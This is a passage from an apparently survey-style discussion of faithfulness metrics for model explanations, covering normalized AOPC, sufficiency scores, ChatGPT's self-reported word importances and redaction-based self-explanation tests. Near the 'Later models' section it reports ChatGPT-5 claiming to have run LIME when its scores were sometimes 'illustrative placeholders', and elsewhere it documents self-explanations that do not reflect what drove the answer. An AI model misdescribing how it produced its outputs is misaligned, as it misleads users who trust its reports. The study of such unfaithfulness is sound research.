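Differences between models cause the same problem for rankings. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC scores across models despite this. Their version of AOPC removes one feature at a time, in ranked order, and averages the fall in the model's output over all steps. To measure sufficiency, they remove the lowest-ranked features first, so a lower score is better.

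They show the problem with two models that simply add up four features, each of which is present:

first model: .2, .3, .1, .4

second model: 0, .1, .7, .2

Both models output 1.0, and the correct ranking for each is obvious from the numbers. But that ranking gets a comprehensiveness of .75 for the first model and .90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one feature. Rescaling by the null difference wouldn't remove this gap, because the null difference is 1.0 for both models.

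Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering could get for that model and that input, and rescale between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The paper's algorithm uses this version, but the equation in the main text subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, which appears to be a misprint. With this rescaling, the correct ranking scores 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency for both models.

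In the four-word review, removing the words in the order A, B, C, D lowers the probability by .11, .35, .45 and .45, for an average of .34. No other order does better. The worst order, D, C, B, A, averages .145. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore scores 1, and A, C, B, D, which averages .29, scores .74.

The set {A, B} has a normalised comprehensiveness of only .78, although no other pair of words scores as high. This is because the null difference compares a set with removing the whole review. Normalized AOPC instead compares a ranking with the best possible ranking, so its scores aren't comparable with those for sets, even though both scales run from 0 to 1. An equivalent of Normalized AOPC for sets would have to use the best and worst sets of the same size.

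The limits vary a lot between models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around .3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around .8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of .25 would be excellent for the first model and mediocre for the second.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve models and eight ranking methods on five datasets. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much normalisation changed the order of the models. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated. For comprehensiveness on the longer texts, it was .93 on IMDB film reviews but only .25 on AG-News news items. For sufficiency, it ranged from .43 on SST-2 to 1.0 on SNLI. The order of the ranking methods within a model changed much less, with correlations between .81 and .99. Someone choosing between methods for only one model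 can probably skip the normalisation, as Edin and colleagues also say.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Ordinary AOPC takes one run of the model per feature, but an exact search for the limits tries every ordering, and 12 features have about 479 million. The practical version uses beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the best few, B, at each step. It takes about B × n² runs for n features. With B = 5 and BERT, a small model by current standards, a text of 100 features took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A beam of 5 was enough for most of the datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, perhaps because some features there have an effect only when removed together. Once found, the limits can be reused for every ranking of the same input by the same model.

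### European Court of Human Rights cases

The null-difference scores are still in use. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a legal language model to predict from a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .77. They compared two ways of selecting passages. MaRC adjusts a mask over the text until the selected part is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. ISR, adapted from Chrysostomou and Aletras, tries several ranking methods and lengths for each text and keeps the selection whose removal changes the output most. The table includes some of the ranking methods ISR uses, and the last column gives the model's F1 when it was given only the selected text.

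| Selection method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .25 | .45 | .51 |
| LIME | .31 | .46 | .56 |
| Attention | .26 | .42 | .73 |
| Attention scaled by gradients | .31 | .53 | .57 |
| ISR | .28 | .62 | .60 |
| MaRC | .61 | .78 | .58 |

Random passages achieve a normalised comprehensiveness of .45, so that score is no better than chance, even though it sounds like nearly half of what is possible. ISR's sufficiency is only .03 above random. MaRC is well ahead on both tests, which is partly to be expected because it optimises for them.

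Attention's normalised scores are about the same as random, or slightly worse, but the classifier was right more often from attention's selections than from any other method's. These results can differ because the removal tests measure confidence in the original answer, and F1 measures agreement with the Court. Someone choosing a method from the first two columns would rule out the method with the highest F1.

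Namazov and colleagues warn that each method determined how much text it selected, which may have affected the normalised scores. To remove this effect, they used ROAR, which deletes the same share of tokens for every method and retrains the classifier on what is left. Attention then did best, and ISR beat MaRC. This reverses the order in the table, but the amount of text selected isn't necessarily the reason. Judging by the average number and length of their passages, MaRC selected about 519 tokens per case and ISR about 570, so MaRC's lead over ISR in the table didn't come from selecting more text. The reversal could also come from retraining the classifier, or from deleting tokens by their individual scores, which may suit methods that select whole passages less well.

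A legal expert then read the selections for ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The expert judged that the passages neither supported the finding nor were enough to reach it in nine of the ten cases for ISR and seven of the ten for MaRC. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second expert's own highlights were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183) and far more convincing. This is strong evidence against showing such selections to lawyers as reasons, but it isn't evidence that the selections are unfaithful, because the classifier may have relied on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer.

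### What a sufficiency score means in absolute terms

The random row provides a baseline for a score, but it doesn't show whether a good sufficiency score means that a highlight is informative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025) tested this on human highlights, using ERASER's original direction, in which lower is better. It covers six datasets, including SST, e-SNLI and a collection of hate speech, and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. If a low score identifies informative highlights, texts with low scores should be easier to classify, and training a model to attend to those highlights should help.

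The results supported neither expectation. Across datasets, the expected relationship appeared only for BERT and could have been due to chance (correlation of −.49, p = .33). For individual texts, the relationship was often the opposite of the expected one. On the task where attending to highlights had helped BERT most, the trained model was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

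*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* concludes that sufficiency mainly captures how the rest of the text interacts with the highlight, and proposes calling it "contextual impact". The name seems apt, but part of the reversal follows from how the paper computes sufficiency. It uses the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the probability of the label the model predicted. With two classes, the probability of the correct label can fall by more than .50 only if it started above .50, which means the model had classified the full text correctly. It can rise by more than .50 only if the model had been wrong. The paper's plot for BERT shows exactly these two thresholds.

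Several people marked each post in the hate-speech data, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared the words that at least one person marked with the words that everyone marked. The larger sets, which included words marked by only some people, had better sufficiency for all four models. The paper takes this as a sign that the disputed words carry useful information. They may, but larger sets usually score better on this test anyway, so the result would need to be compared with the effect of adding the same number of random words.

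The broader conclusion holds despite these objections, because sufficiency is a difference. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of .50 with no words. If it gives .99 for both the full text and the highlight, sufficiency is 0. If it gives .55 for both, sufficiency is also 0, although this highlight contains almost no evidence. Normalising doesn't separate the two cases, since both highlights score a perfect 1. The rise from the empty input to the highlight, which is the numerator of the normalised formula, does separate them: it is .49 in the first case and .05 in the second. Reporting this rise along with N would show how much evidence the highlight contains.

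Using sufficiency as a quality filter has also worked poorly. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, used 99,125 highlights that specialists had made in cancer pathology reports, averaging about 14 words each. They added to the training data of two classifiers either all the highlights or only those whose reversed but unnormalised sufficiency score reached a cut-off. For both classifiers, a strict cut-off of .817 did worse than a lenient one of .2. Average F1 across cancer sites for the first classifier was .571 with all the highlights, .586 with the lenient cut-off and .580 with the strict one. For the second, the figures were .617, .620 and .610.

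## ChatGPT's most important words and the top-k measures

A language model can produce its own highlight. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how such explanations look in everyday use. A user pasted a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film into ChatGPT and asked whether it was positive. ChatGPT answered that it appeared to be, and cited the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth". The user hadn't asked for reasons, and the answer didn't show which phrase mattered most. The paper was among the first to put such lists through removal tests, and it scored them alongside rankings cut to the same length. The version of ChatGPT it tested is long out of date, but the method still matters for comparing sets with rankings.

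### Four prompts

Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 random sentences from SST, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, counting punctuation marks as words. For each sentence, they asked for a class (1 for positive, 0 for negative), a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation. In explain-then-predict prompts the explanation came first, so it was already in the model's context when the model answered, while in predict-then-explain prompts the answer came first. For each order, they used one prompt to request a score between −1 and 1 for every word and another to request only the most significant words.

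Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the full scores as a formatted Python list, because other instructions produced inconsistent layouts. They worried that this unnatural task might make the scores less faithful, so they added the top-k prompts, which are closer to how people explain things. For a sentence that begins "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT chose "rhythms", "experience" and "watch" with both top-k prompts. Its confidence was .9 when it gave the explanation first and .8 when it gave the answer first.

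The paper gives the number of words to name as k = min(1, ⌊L/5⌋), where L is the length of the sentence and the brackets mean rounding down. This formula never gives more than 1, but the printed prompts specify three words. The min is presumably a mistake for max, which would give three words for a sentence of average length and at least one for a very short sentence. Unlike ERASER's k_d, which is fixed for each dataset, this k grows with the length of the sentence.

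The top-k prompts also ask for the words in order "from the most positive sentiment to the least positive sentiment", which isn't an order of importance. In a negative review, "terrible" would come last even if the classification depended entirely on it. Huang and colleagues rightly ignore the order and treat the list as an unranked set.

### Cutting a ranking to the same length

Write S for the k selected words and f(x) for the model's score on the full sentence x. The three top-k measures are:

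comp@k = f(x) − f(x without S)

suff@k = f(x) − f(S alone)

DF_MIT@k = 1 if removing S changes the answer, and 0 otherwise

The measures comp@k and suff@k are ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency, computed for a single set of k words. DF_MIT@k adapts an older test, the "decision flip", which checks whether the model's answer changes when the most important token is removed. An unranked set has no single most important word, so DF_MIT@k removes all k words together. Its average over many sentences is the share of answers that changed. Higher is better for comp@k and DF_MIT@k, and lower is better for suff@k.

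The printed formulas contain a subscript error. The text defines versions of the sentence with k words removed or kept, but the formulas use the symbol that elsewhere in the paper denotes removing a single word w. As printed, the formula for comp@k would measure the effect of deleting one word.

To score a ranking on these measures, Huang and colleagues kept its k highest-scored words and broke ties at random. They did this for ChatGPT's own full scores and for two traditional methods, LIME and occlusion. Occlusion scores each word by how much f falls when that word alone is removed. Every method selects k words from the same sentence, so none gets an advantage from selecting more. This is the main strength of the design, and it removes the objection about size that remained for human highlights and automatically selected passages.

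Ties are a substantial problem because ChatGPT used very few distinct scores. On average, a sentence had 2.72 different scores with the explain-then-predict prompt and 5.69 with the predict-then-explain prompt. In a sentence praising "this wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", for example, ChatGPT gave "wonderful" a score of 1 and five other words a score of .5 when it explained first. The sentence's length makes k equal to 3, so the top k words are "wonderful" and any two of the five tied words, which gives ten possible sets. Averaging over all ten would remove the effect of choosing among them arbitrarily.

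Occlusion has even more ties. With the explain-then-predict prompt, 82.6% of words had no effect when deleted individually. Only about three words in an average sentence therefore had a nonzero score, and some of those scores may have been negative. Many of occlusion's three-word sets must have contained words picked at random.

Two of the paper's five original measures have no top-k version because they need a full ranking of the words. DF_Frac removes words in ranked order and records what fraction of the sentence must be removed before the answer changes. A set doesn't specify which of its words to remove first, or which of the other words to remove next once those are gone. Deletion rank correlation deletes each word separately and checks whether words with higher scores have larger effects. A set doesn't rank the words inside it or the words outside it, so there is no full ranking to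 correlate with the effects.

One example sentence in the paper shows how the measures differ. ChatGPT's score for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was .90. Removing "ever" left it at .90, and removing "greatest" as well lowered it to .80. The sentence has ten words and marks, so k is 2, and the set {"ever", "greatest"} has a comp@2 of .10 and no decision flip. Removing "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" next left the score at .80, and then removing "One" lowered it to .50. If .50 counts as a changed answer, DF_Frac is 5/10. Calculating DF_Frac requires an order for the first five removals, which the set does not provide.

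### The direction of the score for negative reviews

ERASER's formulas use the probability of the answer the model originally gave. ChatGPT's interface didn't provide probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence ChatGPT stated in its reply as f. It is unclear what that number means, because the prompts describe it as confidence in the chosen class, but the formula for DF_MIT@k checks whether it is above .5, which only makes sense for a probability of "positive".

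Suppose ChatGPT classifies a review as negative with a confidence of .80. After the selected words disappear, it classifies the remaining text as positive with a confidence of .60. The scores then depend on what f means:

| Meaning of f | Before | After | comp@k | Flip by the .5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as written | .80 | .60 | .20 | no |
| Probability of "positive" | .20 | .60 | −.40 | yes |
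| Probability of the original answer | .80 | .40 | .40 | yes |

Only the last row follows ERASER. The paper doesn't describe a conversion, and its examples suggest two different meanings for the score. A review that calls a film a "hideous, confusing spectacle" has a score of .00, which looks like a probability of "positive". Another review, which complains that the star "spends the entirety of the film in a coma", has class 0 and a confidence of .70, which must mean ChatGPT was fairly sure the review was negative.

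Another difficulty is that ChatGPT gave the value .50 to sentences with little content left. If f is the probability of "positive", a drop from .90 to .50 counts as a flip because .50 isn't above .5, but a rise from .10 to .50 doesn't. Removing all the evidence can therefore flip the prediction for a positive review but not for a negative one, which flips only if what remains is rated positive.

Selecting the top words from the full scores has the same problem, because −1 stands for negative sentiment. In the coma review, "good" scored .8, "sign" .6, "never" −.5 and "coma" −.7. Keeping the highest scores selects "good" and "sign" and leaves out "never" and "coma", the two words that best explain the negative verdict. A correct truncation would reverse the signs for negative reviews. The paper doesn't mention doing this, and it might not have worked for every prompt. In one predict-then-explain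 example, ChatGPT classified a review as negative without giving any word a negative score.

### The results

"Self-scores" are ChatGPT's full scores cut to k words, and "named words" are the sets from the top-k prompts.

| Method | comp@k | suff@k | DF_MIT@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explain-then-predict** | | | |
| Occlusion | .16 | .34 | .29 |
| LIME | .17 | .28 | .40 |
| Self-scores | .11 | .32 | .32 |
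| Named words | .10 | .27 | .34 |
| **Predict-then-explain** | | | |
| Occlusion | .11 | .29 | .17 |
| LIME | .18 | .26 | .31 |
| Self-scores | .11 | .30 | .29 |
| Named words | .11 | .25 | .31 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the named words are not distinctively better and that no method clearly wins. They advise caution about similar explanations in everyday use. This is a fair summary, although LIME does slightly better than it suggests. LIME has the best comp@k in both halves of the table, the best or joint best flip rate, and a suff@k within .01 of the best. It may also have been at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues used about 183 altered copies of each sentence, while the standard software uses 5,000. They used so few because even 183 took some 20 minutes. The named words came with the prediction and took almost no extra computation, so matching the other methods would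 be a good result for them.

With only 100 sentences, most of these differences are too small to interpret. A flip rate of about .30 has a standard error of roughly .05, and the gap between .31 and .29 is two sentences. Occlusion's .17 in the lower half is the only flip rate that clearly differs from the others, and the random words in its sets may be part of the reason. A paired comparison would have been more precise, since all the methods scored the same sentences, but the paper doesn't report one.

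The comp@k and flip columns are also hard to reconcile. For the named words with the explanation first, 34% of answers changed, but the average fall in score was only .10. A fall from .80 to .50 in each of those sentences would account for the entire average. Either the scores for the other two thirds of the sentences hardly changed, or rises in some sentences cancelled falls in others. A mix-up over direction in the negative reviews would produce such rises.

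The methods mostly picked different words from one another, even though their scores were close. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all the explanations may be mediocre and a much better one may exist. The table doesn't show which is the case, mainly because it has no row for randomly chosen words.

### What random words would have scored

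Huang and colleagues took their original five measures from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), which did include a random ranking. Zhou and Shah tested RoBERTa on SST and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every possible cut-off, from no words to the whole sentence. Random rankings scored .218 for comprehensiveness and .212 for sufficiency, while LIME scored .682 and .033.

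The two random scores are nearly equal because removing 5 random words from an 18-word sentence leaves 13 random words, the same as keeping 13 random words. Over all the cut-offs, both averages therefore cover the same kinds of partial sentence. For any model, a random ranking should on average get the same score on both measures, so comprehensiveness minus sufficiency should average 0.

This gives a baseline for ChatGPT's full rankings, which Huang and colleagues scored in the same way. With the explanation first, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency was −.11 for occlusion, −.05 for LIME and −.06 for the self-scores. All three did worse than a random ranking would on average. With the answer first, the differences were −.03, .07 and .05, respectively. By comparison, LIME's difference on RoBERTa was .649. The self-scores were "on par" with traditional methods, as Huang and colleagues say,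 but none of the methods did much better than chance on ChatGPT. The negative values could be noise or another sign of a mix-up over direction.

The same calculation doesn't work for the top-k table. In an 18-word sentence, removing 3 words leaves 15 and keeping 3 leaves only 3, so the two tests don't cover the same partial sentences. The table needed its own random row, with k random words from each sentence. Without one, even the scale of the numbers is hard to judge. If a typical full review scored about .85, a suff@k between .25 and .34 means that the selected words alone scored between .51 and .60, close to the .50 that ChatGPT gave when almost nothing was left.

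Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, ran a similar comparison that shows how much this row can matter. They asked models to name as many words as people had marked in each text, cut rankings to the same length, masked the words and counted how often the answer changed. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8B, an open model, before any additional training. MedicalBios is a set of short biographies, which the model must match to medical occupations.

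| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 15.3 | 1.3 | 36.9 |
| Ranked highest by gradients | 22.0 | 17.7 | 27.0 |
| Random | 18.0 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| Marked by people | 24.0 | 1.3 | 40.5 |
| All words | 79.0 | 1.3 | 67.6 |

On MedicalBios, the named words did far better than random words and better than the gradient ranking. On e-SNLI, they did slightly worse than random words, which the 15.3% alone doesn't show. The FEVER column barely tests the explanations, because masking the entire text changed fewer answers than masking a few random words. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute such results to models that give most inputs the same label. After they trained Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, masking the named words changed 22.3% of answers, compared with 28.3% for random words and 46.0% for the best gradient method.

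Traditional rankings can fail this comparison too. *ICE* (2026) tested rankings against random ones and found that the real ranking lost more often than it won in 18 of 56 English-language settings that deleted words. Most of these failures involved gradient methods.

### Round numbers and removals that change nothing

ChatGPT's written confidences were nearly always round numbers such as .50, .80 or .90. If confidence moves in steps of .10, an extra drop of one step on ten out of 100 sentences is enough to raise comp@k from .10 to .11, as is an extra drop of .50 on two sentences.

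Huang and colleagues tried to get finer word scores by showing ChatGPT examples with scores to three decimal places. ChatGPT then copied values from the examples. "Great" had a score of .825 in one example, and ChatGPT gave it exactly .825 in a new sentence. A copied score can't reflect what the word contributed to the new answer.

Newer models also tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4% of cases but was right in only 79% of those. Still, models were generally more confident when they were right. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better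 than the usual one for every model. For removal tests, though, the probability the model assigns to each answer is a better measure wherever the interface provides it, because it can register changes too small to alter a written number.

More precise numbers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many removals may have had no effect on ChatGPT's judgement. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could have inferred the missing words or treated the gaps as typing errors. The fantasy-adventure sentence fits this explanation, because "One of the family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies" still reads like praise with a word missing, and the score fell sharply only when "One" was removed, which broke the phrase. If the model filled the gap, "greatest" may have mattered a lot even though deleting it lowered the score by only .10.

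Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further, arguing that removal tests don't suit self-explanations. Language models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, because they rely on what they learned in training instead of the text. But they acknowledge that this behaviour can also count against the explanation. If a model lists "superb" as the word that decided its answer but would have given the same answer without it, a low score is correct. The objection to removal tests is stronger when the model reconstructs the deleted word, because then the test hasn't removed the evidence. Comparing deletion with a neutral replacement word would help distinguish these cases.

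### A different prompt makes a different model

A language model's answer depends on its whole prompt, including any request for an explanation, so Huang and colleagues point out that changing the prompt in effect creates a different model. ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when the prompt asked only for a prediction. Asking for full scores lowered this to 85% with the explanation first and 88% with the answer first, and the top-k prompts lowered it to 80% and 83%, respectively. The drop from 92% to 80% means that at least 12 of the 100 answers changed.

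For this reason, Huang and colleagues calculated occlusion and LIME separately for each order, using the prompt whose predictions they were explaining. With explain-then-predict, the model also wrote a new explanation before each prediction on a shortened sentence, so a fall in f can come from the missing words or from a change in what the model wrote about the remaining words.

The named words don't fit into this scheme. Huang and colleagues had to use a top-k prompt to get them, but wanted to compare them with explanations of the full-score model, so they treated the words as if an outside explainer had supplied them. That is a legitimate way to test whether the words matter to the full-score model, but it no longer tests whether a model can explain itself.

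It isn't certain that they did this. The headings of the top-k results list accuracies of 80% and 83%, which belong to the top-k prompts. If those prompts also supplied f, the named words were genuine self-explanations and the self-scores came from a different model. The comparison would then favour the named words. In either case, the two sets of scores could be close by coincidence.

Part of the problem is avoidable. Both predict-then-explain prompts mention the explanation at the start, so the request can affect the prediction even though the prediction comes first. If the first message asks only for the answer and a second asks for the important words, the model makes its prediction before it sees the request. The test can then use the short original prompt to calculate f.

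In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two models based on Llama 2 for the sentiment of a short text, then for the single most important word. They replaced that word with a visible redaction mark instead of deleting it, following *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). On 1,000 texts, the redaction changed the smaller model's answer in 12.4% of cases and the larger model's in 13.4%.

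Those rates are low partly because redacting a single word often can't change the answer. Doi and colleagues tested every word and found that redacting the one that most lowered the model's confidence changed the answer in only 34.2% and 30.4% of cases. With two possible answers, no other single word could do better, so the smaller model reached about 36% of the attainable rate and the larger one about 44%. Training the models to name the most influential words raised their rates on other texts from 12.0% to 30.0% and from 14.0% to 25.5%. Huang and colleagues give no such maximum for their flip rates, so a rate of .34 might be close to the best that three words could achieve or far below it.

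### Later models

Later studies changed both the test and the model, so none shows directly how a newer system would have scored in Huang and colleagues' table. The closest is *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* by Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025). They asked GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B for the one, two or three most important words in each of 100 sentences from SST-2, a two-class version of the same reviews. They then masked those words and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. With three words masked, the classification changed for 81% of sentences with GPT-4o and 91% with LLaMA3-70B.

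These rates are far above Huang and colleagues' .31 and .34, but they measure something different, because this test lets the model add evidence for the other side instead of only removing words. In "a film about a family", replacing the neutral word "film" with "disaster" would be enough to change the prediction. Random words might therefore score well too, but Tan and colleagues don't include them as a baseline. Their results are more useful for comparing ways of asking the model for its important words. Showing GPT-4o a minimally edited review with the opposite sentiment before it chose its words raised the rate for one word from 62% to 69%, but the rate for three words only from 81% to 83%.

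The best newer evidence goes against the claim that self-explanations are on par with traditional methods. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera in two shops' catalogues. The models scored every field or word, and Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of them in ranked order. They measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy (its F1 score), where lower is better. The models' own scores gave areas between .13 and .32, depending on the model and prompt. Methods that probe the model with altered records stayed below .10, and their advantage was statistically significant in every comparison.

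Those methods owe some of their lead to working in much the same way as the test. Still, the experiment used ten datasets and counted changed answers, so it could detect a difference much better than a test on 100 sentences with rounded confidences. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had calculated their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, though it sometimes described the values as "illustrative placeholders".

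The models' choice of features was evidently good enough to guide a search, even though their scores ranked the features poorly. Teofili and colleagues also took the top features from three different prompts, kept the ones that appeared most often, and ran the slower methods on that shortlist only. The results were nearly as good as a full search's, with an average difference of .01 for one of the methods, and the computation fell by up to a factor of ten. The shortlist could be generous, since it began with half of all the fields when the features were whole fields, and it grew if the selected features had too little total weight. For single words, however, it began with only five.

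## Words a language model says it needs

Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT how many words to name, whereas Madsen and colleagues let the model choose the number. They asked it for the most important words for determining a text's sentiment, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". The resulting list is still unranked, but it implies that the sentiment cannot be determined without those words, and removing them tests that prediction directly.

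### From a score to a pass or a fail

In the paper's worked examples, the check takes three separate conversations with the same model:

1. The model classifies the full text. The prompt warns that some words may be redacted and offers four answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".
2. The model explains. In the attribution style it lists words, and a script replaces them with a visible redaction mark wherever they occur. In the redaction style the model rewrites the text itself, putting the mark in place of the important words.
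3. The model classifies the redacted text with the same prompt as in step 1. The explanation passes if the answer is "unknown".

The last conversation has to be new, because if the request for essential words were still in the conversation, the model might answer "unknown" just to be consistent with it. Separate conversations also prevent the request for an explanation from changing the original answer, which was a problem with ChatGPT. The drawback is that the model explains without access to its original answer. It lists words that matter for the sentiment of the text, and the check treats them as the reasons for that answer.

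Write g for the answer the model gives in words. Then:

pass(S) = 1 if g(x without S) is "unknown", and 0 otherwise

The faithfulness rate is the average of pass(S) over all the texts that the model classified correctly in step 1. Unlike comprehensiveness, this check only records whether the model answers "unknown", so it needs neither probabilities nor the rounded confidences that ChatGPT wrote. The "unknown" option also helps with a weakness of DF_MIT@k, where a model had to choose a class even after losing all its evidence and could repeat its original answer by default.

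The drawback is that the result depends on how readily the model answers "unknown". Suppose the invented model for the four-word review gives that answer whenever its probability of "positive" is from .40 to .60. Removing "superb" and "moving" leaves .60, so {A, B} passes. Removing "superb" and "drama" leaves .80, so {A, C} fails. If the model instead answered "unknown" only from .45 to .55, {A, B} would also fail, even though the probabilities were the same.

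### Different explanations with the same result

One example in the paper is a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls it "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Ned has an Irish accent. Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst" as the words it needed. It still answered "negative" when both words were hidden, so the explanation failed. The complaints about the setting and the accent were still there, and most readers could guess the missing words.

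When prompted to redact the review itself, Llama 2 hid "aKelly" (a typing error in the review), "America" and "Irish", but left "awful" and "worst" visible. This explanation also failed. Both explanations score 0, even though the list of "awful" and "worst" was incomplete but sensible and the redaction missed the two most negative words in the review. Comprehensiveness calculated from probabilities would probably have given them different scores.

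Explanations that pass the test can also differ in quality. In another example, a two-sentence story says that Mary went back to the office and John went back to the bathroom, and the question is where Mary is. Llama 2 listed "back" and "office", and answered "unknown" once both were hidden. The explanation passed, although hiding "office" alone would presumably have been enough. In a news item about Microsoft's e-mail service, Llama 2 had to decide whether Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. It redacted "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also the names of three rival companies. It then answered "unknown", and its comment mentioned only the missing service name and amount.

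Madsen and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness is a matter of degree. They defend their pass-or-fail test by saying that a model's answers are discrete and that the average over many texts is still graded. But that average is the share of texts that passed, so it doesn't show how close the failed texts came to passing. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* found that, for free-text explanations, metrics with continuous scores were better than pass-or-fail metrics at telling faithful from unfaithful explanations.

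### Results for five models from 2023

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They used the test portions of four datasets: 25,000 film reviews (IMDB), 1,000 very simple stories with a question (bAbI-1), 600 longer stories with multiple-choice questions (MCTest), and 277 paragraphs that may or may not imply a given statement (RTE).

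The pass rates, which the paper presents as charts, vary widely. Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. On film reviews, Mistral's word lists did far better than any other model's, including those of a Llama 2 ten times its size. On bAbI-1, Falcon 40B's redactions did worse than the smaller Falcon's, although each question depends on about two words. Falcon 40B did much better on film reviews and MCTest when it redacted the text than when it listed words. The largest Llama 2's word lists were faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1.

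The wording of the prompts made little difference. For both styles, Madsen and colleagues tried six variants on the largest Llama 2, combining two redaction marks with three ways of asking: neutrally, about what "you" would need, or about what a human would need. Asking about "you" might have helped if the model had special knowledge of its own behaviour, but it hardly changed the results.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust self-explanations in general, because their faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. This seems right, but the comparisons between models are weaker than they look. Mistral may have picked better words from the film reviews, listed more of them, or been more likely to answer "unknown" when any words were redacted. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the lists, or how often each model answered "unknown" when the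 same number of words was redacted at random. Either would have helped to tell these possibilities apart.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed check is less informative than a pass, because it shows only that this prompt produced an inadequate list. The model might have produced a good one with a different prompt. They still consider a single failing prompt a serious problem, since an ordinary user will ask only once and probably believe the reply.

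### Redacting everything

The check doesn't limit the size of the selection. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could redact an entire paragraph, which would count as faithful but be of little use. They didn't see this happen, though milder padding did occur, as with the three rival companies.

A matching sufficiency test hides everything except the selected words and requires the model to give its original answer. It can catch a selection that makes the question unanswerable when hidden but doesn't contain the evidence for the answer. In the story about the office, hiding "Mary" might be enough to produce "unknown", because the text would no longer identify who went there, but "Mary" alone doesn't support the answer "office". The test doesn't prevent a model from selecting the whole text, which passes this test too.

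A size limit keeps a model from passing by selecting the whole text. For this reason, Doi and colleagues asked for a single word and discarded replies that named more. But the limit has to suit the text. No two-word selection from the Ned Kelly review would pass if the complaints about the setting and the accent are enough for "negative". If the model chooses how many words to select, the evaluator can also redact the same number of random words and subtract the random pass rate from the model's. Selecting the whole text then earns no credit, because a random selection of that size is also the whole text.

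The evaluator can also trim a padded list after it passes, by restoring one word at a time and leaving it visible if the answer is still "unknown". This would remove "back" from the list for Mary. In the Hotmail example it might remove too much, since hiding either "Hotmail" or "250MB" may be enough, and the list would then lose whichever word the evaluator restored first.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. The list of "awful" and "worst" was incomplete, and the list with "back" was probably unsound. Selecting the whole text guarantees completeness but reduces soundness.

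Luo and colleagues use the keep-only operation to repair answers instead of scoring explanations. A second language model identifies the information that the answer relied on, according to the explanation, and rewrites the question without the rest. The original model then answers the rewritten question in a new conversation, and this becomes the final answer. They tested the method on 100 questions for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B where a remark such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" had changed the model's answer.

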